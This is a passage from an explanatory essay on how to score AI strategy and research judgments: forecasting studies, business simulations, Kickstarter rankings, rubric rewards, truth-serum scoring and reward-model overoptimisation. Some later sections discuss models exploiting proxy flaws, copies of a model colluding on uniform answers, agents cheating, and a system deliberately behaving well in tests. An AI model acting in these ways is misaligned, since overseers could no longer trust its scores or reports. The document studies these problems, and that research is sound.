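A little evidence from human forecasters suggests that some short-range skill persists at longer ranges, at least on some topics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They reported in *Futures & Foresight Science* in 2023 that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

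However, Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Countries rarely acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders, so "no change" is usually a good forecast. Research fields and markets can change much faster. The study also covered only two topics, so it is hard to know which other subjects would follow the same pattern.

Ye and colleagues found that training AI forecasters on several dates per event helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for those forecasts, compared with 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days. This is encouraging, but the gain may not carry over to forecasts made five years ahead.

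A researcher could test longer-range forecasts by training a model only on text from before 2015 and asking it about 2020 and 2025. The answers already exist, so the researcher wouldn't have to wait five or ten years for them. But it would be difficult to keep later text out of the training data, and the older text wouldn't cover the current methods that projects A and B are likely to use.

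## Simulated businesses and real ventures as tests of strategy

A simulated company can produce results without a five-year wait. Business schools already use such companies to teach strategy, and a student can run one through eight years in an hour or two. A trainer can also go back to the start, change one decision and see the other result, which the director could not do with projects A and B.

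### Running a battery company for eight years

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation popular in strategy courses. The player manages a fictional company that earns about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer way of storing electricity. Each year, the player forecasts sales and sets a price for both products, then divides a limited research budget among ten possible improvements. The program computes the year's results, which become the starting point for the next year. It ends the game early if the player badly misses the sales forecasts or loses money three years in a row.

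The designers decided in advance how the simulated market works. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery, and no player can fully prevent it. Supercapacitors earn little until several years of focused research push them past a technical threshold, after which sales can grow very fast. Players who switch too early run out of money. Those who ignore supercapacitors can make good profits for eight years but usually finish with a weaker company than they started with.

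The simulation has no randomness, so the same decisions always produce the same results. If a player spends nothing on supercapacitors in year two, a trainer can replay the game with only that amount changed. The difference between the two final results is the exact effect of the decision. But that effect depends on the player's other choices, as it did for the furniture company moving into luxury.

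### One score for three goals

Allen and McDonald measured total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, which they left out of the total to avoid counting it twice. They rescaled each measure so that the worst run in the dataset got 0 and the best got 1, then took the average:

$$C_i=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{x_{ik}-\min_j x_{jk}}{\max_j x_{jk}-\min_j x_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the result of run $i$ on measure $k$.

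Suppose a cautious player scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0 for supercapacitors, while a balanced player scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the balanced player wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If profit counted for 80% of the score and the others for 10% each, the cautious player would win by 0.75 to 0.6. The choice of weights matters in practice because profit and final supercapacitor revenue were barely correlated among the human players (−0.07).

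Those players were 249 business students at a leading American university, and only their first attempts counted. Some models' training data probably included material about the simulation, so Allen and McDonald changed all the names. Supercapacitors, for example, became "Quantum Storage Cell". Four of the six models they checked could explain how to win Back Bay Battery when asked about it by name, but none could give relevant advice about the disguised version.

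Allen and McDonald ran 21 proprietary models and 13 open ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the average student. But several later models that did better on other tests, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the student average. GPT-5 made high profits but put little money into supercapacitors. Some of the later models lost the game early, though a version without early endings gave similar results.

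Allen and McDonald interpret this as a weakness in handling strategic uncertainty. But the models may have been pursuing a different goal, since the instructions didn't tell them what to maximise. To check this, they told the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, which suggests that misreading the goal wasn't its only problem. o3-mini, which had been the best player, now overspent on supercapacitors and lost the game much sooner, so even a small change to the instructions could make a model play much worse. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so it doesn't show whether later models have the same weakness.

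### The designer's theory is the answer key

Supercapacitors succeed in this simulation because its designers decided they would. One designer, Clayton Christensen, is best known for arguing that successful companies fail by neglecting new technologies of this kind, and the students were taking a course that covered the same idea. Many real technologies never take off, but a player who doubts that this one will loses points.

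This flaw is tolerable in a test that a model takes once, but it would be much worse in a reward signal. A model that played thousands of times would learn when sales of the old battery fall and how much research supercapacitors need, even if the names were changed. Chess programs also learn from enormous numbers of games, but they practise under the actual rules of chess, while the rules of a business simulation are somebody's guess about how markets behave.

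A trainer could vary the rules so that the new technology sometimes fails, but someone would have to guess how often, and that guess would determine how bold the model becomes. Suppose investing costs \$2 million and returns \$10 million if the technology takes off. If it takes off in 30% of simulated worlds, investing gains \$1 million on average, and the model learns to invest. At 10%, investing loses \$1 million on average, and the model learns not to.

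*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) suggests building "market engines", which would do for strategy what physics simulators do for robots. Engineers can check a physics simulator by trying the robot in a real room, and a market engine would need a similar check against real businesses.

### Thirty ventures with unknown results

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde's own experiment used 30 real American technology projects from Kickstarter, where people pledge money towards proposed products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, models and people read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most money. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the results, which avoids the leaks that affect pastcasting.

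Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, and a project's number of wins determined its rank. Another 346 managers, recruited online, shared the same comparisons, three each, and their answers produced one combined ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five, as a share of the best possible |
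|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Twelve of the 19 models had a higher correlation than the best investor, but the models varied a lot, and Claude Opus 4.1's correlation was only 0.34. With 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of statistical significance ($p=0.063$). The comparison also favors Gemini, because it was the best of 19 models and the investor was the best of only three. A second test, on 26 new projects and without human forecasters, gave slightly lower correlations, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models again did well, so their success was probably not just luck.

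The managers' ranking was close to random, yet their top five projects raised 85% of the best possible total. They reached that total because they included one project that raised \$481,926, about 41% of what the true top five raised together. No top five without it could have come close to 85%. A reward based on money raised would therefore depend heavily on whether the model picked one very successful project. A reward based on rank would avoid this, but it would give as much credit for ordering two failures correctly as for identifying the success.

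### What early money measures

Kickstarter pledges measure how much people will pay for a product when they see the campaign, but not whether the team can deliver it, make a profit or survive once a larger company copies it. They also favour expensive products, since ten buyers of a \$1,000 machine contribute as much as 1,000 buyers of a \$10 app. Csaszar and colleagues accept that fundraising is an incomplete proxy for a venture's performance. Later profits would reflect more of the strategy, but they take longer to observe and depend more on luck.

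The forecasts also covered only a short period. Three of the campaigns were due to close by 2 November, the last day for predictions, so backers may already have pledged most of the money. The forecasters couldn't see the totals, so the test was fair, but estimating a hidden total is probably easier than judging a company's prospects over five years.

A simple rule might also have done well. Of the first 15 projects in the published list, eight are apps or websites and seven are other products. Ranking the other products above the apps and websites would correctly order 46 of the 56 pairs that contain one of each, or 82%. This rule benefits from hindsight and can't rank two projects of the same type, but it suggests that some of the models' success could come from knowing what kinds of product sell on Kickstarter.

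Even so, testing against money raised is a clear advance on earlier work, which mostly checked whether models agreed with investors. In 2024, Csaszar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's ratings of start-ups and those of expert judges. In the Kickstarter test, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.50 with the best investor's, but it was much closer than the investor's to the actual results. The average of the two rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with those results, lower than Gemini's alone. Training Gemini to agree with that investor would probably have made its forecasts less accurate.

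### What is there to score?

Scholars also disagree about what a test of strategy should measure. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects essays from a debate held in August 2025. Todd Zenger, who moderated the debate, writes that the essays differ over whether strategy is a computational problem, a causal theory, a professional practice or an organisational process.

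Felipe Csaszar, who also worked on the Kickstarter study, takes the computational view. He argues that strategy consists of choosing actions now that create more value later, so AI can learn it if researchers build a clear enough score. He wants forecasting tests on questions such as how share prices will react to an announcement, expert comparisons of plans written by AI and by people, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. An AI system could then search through millions of possible business models, as a chess program searches through moves. This would work only if the score could identify the best of those models, and neither the battery game nor the Kickstarter test comes close to showing that it could.

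Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy, because it recombines patterns from the past while a strategist needs a causal theory of a future that doesn't exist yet. He says a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633 would call Galileo's sun-centred theory wrong. If he is right, predicting what most customers or investors will like is a poor test of strategy, since most people may reject the most valuable strategies. A scorer would have to examine the strategist's theory by asking what must be true for the plan to work and testing those claims one at a time.

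Csaszar replies that people, too, can learn only from the past. His Kickstarter results show that models can judge products they have never seen. But those products included a bottle opener and a basketball app, which hardly require a new theory of the world, so the results don't settle Felin's claim about truly novel strategies.

Mari Sako compares strategists to professionals such as doctors, who diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. According to the editors' introduction to the issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, she considers treatment the hardest part to automate. The battery game leaves this part out, because the player only types a number, which the program carries out perfectly. Scoring strategy as a professional practice would mean following real cases through to the end. Karim Lakhani similarly calls for clinical trials of AI in working organisations. The Kenyan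 trial of business advice was close to this, though it scored the assistant only as a whole.

James Evans thinks AI should bring out useful disagreements within an organisation instead of recommending one answer. A score for the final recommendation would miss much of this. If an adviser's objection persuades a board to drop a bad acquisition, there is no result to score. A trainer could reward the number of different objections, but a model can easily produce objections that nobody needs. It would be better to test whether boards that hear the model's objections make better decisions, but that requires many boards and a long wait.

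### Where AI gets authority first

The editors predict that AI will take over strategic decisions where its performance is easiest to measure, even if those decisions don't require the deepest reasoning. They point to share trading, where companies handed decisions to machines fairly quickly once a trusted measure showed that the machines did better. They list four conditions for handing over a decision: people can score it credibly and repeatedly, mistakes do limited damage, someone can state the goal precisely, and someone is accountable for the result. Decisions about frequent price changes can meet these conditions, but a merger decision meets hardly any.

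This forecast seems plausible, although it is supported mainly by analogy. It also concerns formal authority. AI can influence a merger informally if the chief executive asks a chatbot and follows its advice, even if no one has measured the chatbot's performance.

A good track record can also be misleading. In the same issue, *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market where every company lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent sees only the results of its own choices. The agents explore at first but eventually settle on strategies whose results they predict almost perfectly, while better strategies may remain untried.

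For example, suppose an agent expects one business model to earn \$5 million a year and another to earn \$4 million, when the second would really earn \$8 million. It chooses the first and earns \$5 million every year, exactly as it predicted, so the board sees no reason to interfere. Neshenko and Ryall show that managers could restart the search by adding a new business model to the agent's options, but have less incentive to do so when profits are already high. A simulation could reveal the mistake by running the second business model, provided the simulation's designer had guessed correctly what that model would earn.

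## Signals that need no outcome: rubrics, consistency and scoring judges against each other

The director could score a proposal against a rubric instead of simulating a result. A rubric is a list of criteria, like the ones teachers use to mark essays. A language model can apply one to the plans for projects A and B within minutes, without anyone having to carry out either plan.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

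Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans. They had other models extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. One goal was to design a system that rewrites the instructions for software tools so that language models can use the tools better. About half of its criteria restated requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The rest described features the goal didn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop rewriting.

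During training, the model saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans and could see the criteria. This gave the grader an advantage, because it is easier to notice that a plan has no stopping rule than to think of including one. The grader counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was

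$$r=\frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}}-P$$

where $P$ is 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or had the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that met seven of ten criteria earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. In early experiments without the limit, plans grew much longer, since a long plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and AI judges tend to favour length.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the plans a model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. They also judged that 84% of the criteria were necessary for a good plan. But on feasibility they preferred the trained model's plan only 36% of the time, because it tended to include unnecessary steps. Goel and colleagues think the grader was bad at judging cost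 and effort.

This is stronger evidence than AI judges' votes. The experts expected the trained model's plan to produce better research 73% of the time, but nobody carried out the plans to check.

### Criteria that give away the answer

If a criterion restates the question, a model can satisfy it by paraphrasing the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. At the upper end, a model could satisfy about a third of the criteria without planning anything. Some overlap is reasonable, since a plan should respect the stated constraints, but meeting those criteria doesn't show much skill.

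Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and based the reference answer behind the criteria on its method and experimental design. This cut the share of inferable criteria to 3.7%. But the more closely the criteria follow one published method, the more points a plan probably loses for solving the problem in a different but equally good way. On the *PaperGym* test of methods, even the best model scored under 37 out of 100, and the score doesn't show how many points were lost because plans were bad and how many because they were unusual.

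A grader has better evidence when it can inspect finished work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce figures from published papers, with 60 minutes for each. Their judge could read and rerun the agent's code. Its rubric included whether the experiment tested what the paper described and whether the agent had cheated. The agent never saw the rubric, which made it harder for the agent to tailor its work to the criteria. Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from 20 human experts and report that the judge agreed with them.

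### A sound plan for a pointless project

With a good rubric, a grader can notice that project A has no control group, that its sample is too small, or that its budget leaves out a machine the method needs. Catching these flaws before the work begins saves money. But both teams can fix all the flaws in their plans. Both plans then meet all ten criteria, and the director still doesn't know which project to fund.

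In 1880, a plan to measure the density of the aether could have met every criterion about the quality of the work, with excellent instruments, careful controls and a sensible budget, even though the aether did not exist.

A trainer could add "the question is worth asking" to the rubric, but the grader would then have to make the judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace. Goel and colleagues left judgments of novelty and value to the human researchers who set the goals.

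### Grading a forecast before the event

Rubrics can also provide early rewards for forecasting. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that researches a question in stages. At the end of a stage, it writes notes on its evidence, its current probabilities and what it still needs to find out. A program then clears everything else from its working memory.

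A separate model grades each stage without knowing the outcome. It checks five things: the searches, the treatment of sources, the reasoning, the probabilities and the notes. Each has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. One criterion asks whether the agent counted several reports based on the same source as independent evidence, and another whether a change in its forecast was in proportion to the new evidence. If $x_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, the reward for a stage is

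$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{30}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{15}x_j & \text{if there is no serious violation}\\[2ex] -1 & \text{if there is one}\end{cases}$$

A stage with 24 points earns 0.8, but if the agent invented a fact, it gets −1 however good the rest was.

Chai and colleagues chose this approach after examining 150 attempts by leading agents to answer 30 live prediction-market questions. Attempts with reasoning errors were right about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. The finding could also mean that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy, in which case a rubric that penalised those errors would make the reasoning tidier without improving the forecasts. The agents' later Brier scores (lower is better), shown in the table, are therefore an important test.

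| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained model with note-taking | not reported | 0.193 |
| After training on example transcripts | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rubric rewards, PPO method | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then rubric rewards, GRPO method | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

With PPO, a common training method, rubric rewards accounted for most of the improvement on ForecastBench. On Polymarket they accounted for only 0.015 of the 0.074 improvement, and most of the rest came from note-taking and the example transcripts. The results with GRPO were weaker. Grading the reasoning seems to improve forecasts, but with so few questions the size of the effect is uncertain.

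As in Han and colleagues' study, the agents could look up market prices, and the rubric allowed them to use prices as evidence. One agent raised its forecast that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode from 4% to 95%, partly because it found a high market price. Like the earlier training studies, this test covered only questions that resolved within days or weeks.

### A truth serum for opinions

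A trainer who relies on people to judge whether a question is worth asking needs them to answer carefully and honestly. An expert might hide an unpopular view or agree with the head of the department, and no later result would expose this. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how common each opinion will be. The score favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

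Suppose 100 experts say which project they prefer, and 40 choose A and 60 choose B. Those who chose A predicted on average that 34% of the field would agree with them, while those who chose B predicted that only 22% would choose A. The method combines predictions with a geometric mean, which gives 26.2% for A and 73.0% for B. If $\bar x_k$ is the actual share for answer $k$ and $\bar y_k$ the predicted share, the score for giving that answer is

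$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

Choosing A earns $\ln(40/26.2)\approx0.42$, and choosing B earns $\ln(60/73.0)\approx-0.20$. The minority gets the higher score because its view was more common than expected. A second part of the score rewards each expert for predicting the shares accurately.

An expert who prefers A doesn't know any of this when she answers, and she believes she is in the minority. She should still tell the truth, because her own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share of the field that prefers A is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. Since she prefers A herself, she should raise the probability of the 40% case to 80%. People who prefer B lack this evidence, so she expects them to underestimate how common her view is. If the others are honest, her expected score is 0.17 for answering honestly and −0.12 for pretending to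 prefer B.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more honest.

An honest opinion can still be wrong. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to look for correct answers, by choosing whichever answer was more popular than people had predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so more people choose Harrisburg than predicted. According to MIT News, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions that included state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices.

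In the example above, this method would choose project A, although most experts prefer B. That makes sense if A's supporters know something the others don't. If they simply care more about treating a rare disease, having more supporters than expected doesn't make A the better project.

### Predicting the other judges

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests a simpler method for questions that nobody can settle. It scores forecasters on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers. If one team says project A has a 30% chance of changing its field within 50 years and a second team's median forecast is 35%, the first team's squared error is $0.05^2=0.0025$. Neither team sees the other's answer, so each has to guess what careful people will conclude. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to try for accuracy,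 the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to coordinate on.

In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. Those scored on predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure accuracy only because the questions had answers, and forecasters may find it easier to agree on the truth when some of them have learned from past results on similar questions.

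*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests using the method for long-range scenarios and for comparing policies. It could also score forecasts about the project that the director rejects, which ordinary scoring can do only if she sometimes chooses at random. The score doesn't depend on which project she funds, so a forecaster can't improve it by steering her towards the more predictable one.

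A self-resolving prediction market works on a similar principle. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen described one in 2023. Traders give their forecasts one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After every forecast the market may close at random. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome in scoring the others, while the last few traders receive a fixed payment. If the last forecast is $r$, a trader who said $p$ gets a score based on

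$$r\ln p+(1-r)\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose a trader believes that project A has a 70% chance of success. Later traders may learn something that moves the forecast $r$ to 90% or 50%, but she has no reason to expect one more than the other, so she expects $r$ to average 70%. If she reports $p$, her expected score is therefore $0.7\ln p+0.3\ln(1-p)$, the same as if the real result settled the market. She does best by reporting 70%. This assumes that later traders are honest and use the earlier forecasts sensibly.

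### When the judges share a mistake

These methods all reward some form of agreement among informed people, so they can't detect an error those people share. A physicist in 1880 who gave the aether a 10% chance of existing when other physicists gave it 99% would have been closer to the truth, but reciprocal scoring would have given her a squared error of 0.79. The truth serum wouldn't have penalised her for being in a minority, but it wouldn't have rewarded her for being right either.

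The methods also need judges with separate sources of information. *Collective Revelation* notes that results like Prelec's assume people form their opinions independently, in a way that everyone understands. Copies of one language model break that assumption, since they learned from the same text and share its errors. If a trainer rewarded two copies only for matching each other, both could answer 50% to every question and get a perfect score. Mixing in questions that will resolve, without telling the judges which ones, would make that strategy riskier, but it would not correct a mistake that appears only on the unresolvable questions.

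### Contradictions as evidence

A trainer can find some errors without asking anyone else. Suppose project A's treatment can't be approved unless it passes its main trial, and a model gives it a 30% chance of passing and a 40% chance of approval. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong.

Correcting a contradiction can guarantee a better score. Say the model gives a 60% chance that a rival will release a tool like B's this year and a 60% chance that it won't. Whatever happens, the two Brier scores add up to $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces the total to 0.50. The improvement is certain but small, and the corrected forecasts could still be far off if the rival has secretly cancelled its tool.

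In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested language models on large sets of logically related questions and found that models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the events resolved. Consistency can therefore serve as an evaluation signal for questions about the distant future, but it would be dangerous as the only reward. A model could imagine one detailed future and assign 100% to every event in it and 0% to everything else. Its forecasts would be consistent even if most of them were wrong.

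### Evaluating the system behind the answer

Each score so far depends on what the model or the judges wrote. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which looks at how the output was produced. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, but most people can only find out who wrote and reviewed it.

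For an AI system, the process includes its training, its behaviour on other tasks and whatever researchers can learn about its internal workings. Grading an agent's written reasoning, as with the forecasting rubric, covers only part of this, because the reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer.

Carlsmith writes about alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, but his classification also applies to other fields. In some fields, progress means that a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, experiments or mathematical proofs constrain people's judgments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. The classification depends on the evidence available at the time of judgment, so choosing between A and B is largely conceptual, even though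 experiments will eventually show whether either project works.

He proposes to automate the checkable empirical work first, then use AI researchers to run very large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. In one experiment, physicists from other fields would try to recover recent results in string theory with the help of a capable AI system that hasn't seen them. Success would be evidence that people can use such a system to reach conclusions they couldn't check alone. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them.

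Researchers could also study generalisation directly. They might train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on difficulty 3, which nobody can grade. A trainer could do something similar with research choices, by training on results that arrive within a month and testing on results that take a year. Trusting the system's advice on a five-year project would still be an extrapolation. Carlsmith also warns that this evidence would be misleading if the system deliberately behaved well in tests.

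Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. A trainer might reward a model for predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests. And to find out whether the skill has carried over, someone must be able to recognise a better test. Carlsmith's experiments reduce this problem by using hard questions with hidden answers, but they don't remove it, because questions of value may have no such answer.

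### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

Two other proposals are meant to make difficult judgments easier for people. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which side is right. In decomposition, people or AI systems divide a large question into smaller ones, judge each, and combine the answers. Carlsmith doubts that either method would let a crowd of untrained people evaluate new work in string theory, though he expects both to work better when the judges' skill is closer to the system's.

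Bowkis and colleagues identify a problem that remains even if the judges get every small question right. They imagine ten papers that support the same conclusion but share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose the director has ten such papers on whether project A's method will work on larger samples, and initially puts the chance at 50%. Each experiment would give a favourable result 80% of the time if the method works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the director treats ten favourable results as independent, they multiply the odds by $2^{10}=1024$ and leave about a 0.1% chance that the method fails.

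Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the laboratory technique behind all ten papers is faulty, and that a faulty technique gives favourable results 80% of the time whether or not the method works. After ten favourable results, the chance that the method fails is about 17%. A judge who checked the papers one at a time could describe each correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

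Debate works well when a conclusion depends on a chain of logical steps, because an opponent can attack the weakest step and the judge needs to examine only that one. Here no single paper is wrong. An opponent could point out the shared technique only if someone had noticed it, and the judge would still have to decide whether the chance of a fault was 20% or 2%. With decomposition, whoever combines the answers has to make that judgment. Decomposition can still help if the smaller questions are easier, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but existing methods don't include a way to recombine correlated answers.

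As one remedy, they suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another system can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have fewer studies to weigh, though the condensed studies could preserve an error that ran through all the originals. They also propose testing AI systems on sets of related events whose outcomes become known. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that five drug trials based on the same biological theory will all fail. Treating the trials as independent would usually make that estimate too low, and comparing estimates with results would reveal the error.

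## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Researchers usually test a proxy on ordinary proposals, which nobody wrote to score well on it. A proxy can pass that test and still fail when a director funds only the top-scoring proposal, or when a trainer rewards a model for high scores. The highest scores are partly the result of errors in the proposals' favour, and a model in training can learn to cause such errors. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the true outcome stops improving or gets worse.

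### The best of 100 proposals

Suppose a proposal's score is $M=G+E$, where $G$ is its true value and $E$ is an independent error. $G$ and $E$ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.71, close to what Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on the Kickstarter projects.

The director scores 100 proposals and funds the winner, whose score averages about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of a high score is error, and the winner is worth about 1.8. Scoring without error would have picked a proposal worth about 2.5.

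This is disappointing but not dangerous. The best of 10,000 proposals would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7, so more selection still helps. The director can also correct for the error, because the expected value of a proposal with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The correction can change her choice if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if project A scores 3 with an error variance of 3 and project B scores 2 with an error variance of 1, their expected values are 0.75 and 1, so she should fund B.

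### One flaw in 100

Now suppose the scorer has a flaw that adds 10 points to one proposal in 100, regardless of its value. On randomly chosen pairs, the flaw lowers the scorer's accuracy only from 75% to 74.5%, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. But the highest-scoring of 100 proposals is now worth about 0.8 on average, less than half as much as before. A group of ten rarely contains a flawed score, so the director would do better to choose from only ten proposals, where the highest-scoring one is worth about 1.0 on average.

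El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when selecting for a high proxy score backfires. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. If the score's errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers shrinks extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, very large errors are much more common, and that correlation can turn negative.

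They also suggest a rough limit on selection for errors with thick tails. If the overall correlation is $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to pick a smaller share of candidates than

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the director should select no fewer than roughly the top half. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit would rule out any selection in the first example, where the correlation was 0.71, although selection worked fairly well there. The director therefore can't work out how selective to be from the correlation alone. She also needs to know how often the scorer makes very large errors, which rarely show up in a small test.

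The worst case in that analysis occurs when bad proposals have the largest errors. This seems plausible for research, since a team without pilot data can promise more than a team whose claims are limited by its data.

Training reinforces any proposal that happens to exploit a flaw in the proxy, so such proposals become more common. Their share could grow from one in 100 to nearly all proposals.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

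Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can come apart from the goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting high scores also selects lucky errors, as in the best-of-100 example.
- **Extremal:** the highest scores lie outside the range where the proxy worked. A scorer may learn from two-page plans that longer ones are better, then prefer a plan of 50 pages.
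- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy without changing what made it a sign of success. A team can improve its pilot results by choosing an easier first experiment, and the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats improved the proxy while raising the death rate.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Applicants who know that a funder uses a learned citation judge could fill their abstracts with fashionable topics.

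These failures often occur together, but they need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes regressional failure as the easiest to fix, since a statistical correction like the one above deals with it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the proxy can work well until it suddenly fails.

### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a trainer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, using 90,000 labels in the main experiments. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and checked the results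 with the gold judge.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. In one set of experiments, the language model wrote $n$ answers and the small reward model picked the best. The gold score then followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. For the best of 100 answers, $d$ is about 1.9. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it predicts no gain at all. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

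For reinforcement learning, the curve was $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Bell-curve errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because with such errors more selection would keep helping. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failures.

Larger reward models and more training data both allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. Newer models may need fewer, but dataset size could still be a problem when training on expert preferences, since the TASTE benchmark has only 92 pairs.

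*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a simpler curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the problem probably did not come from length alone.

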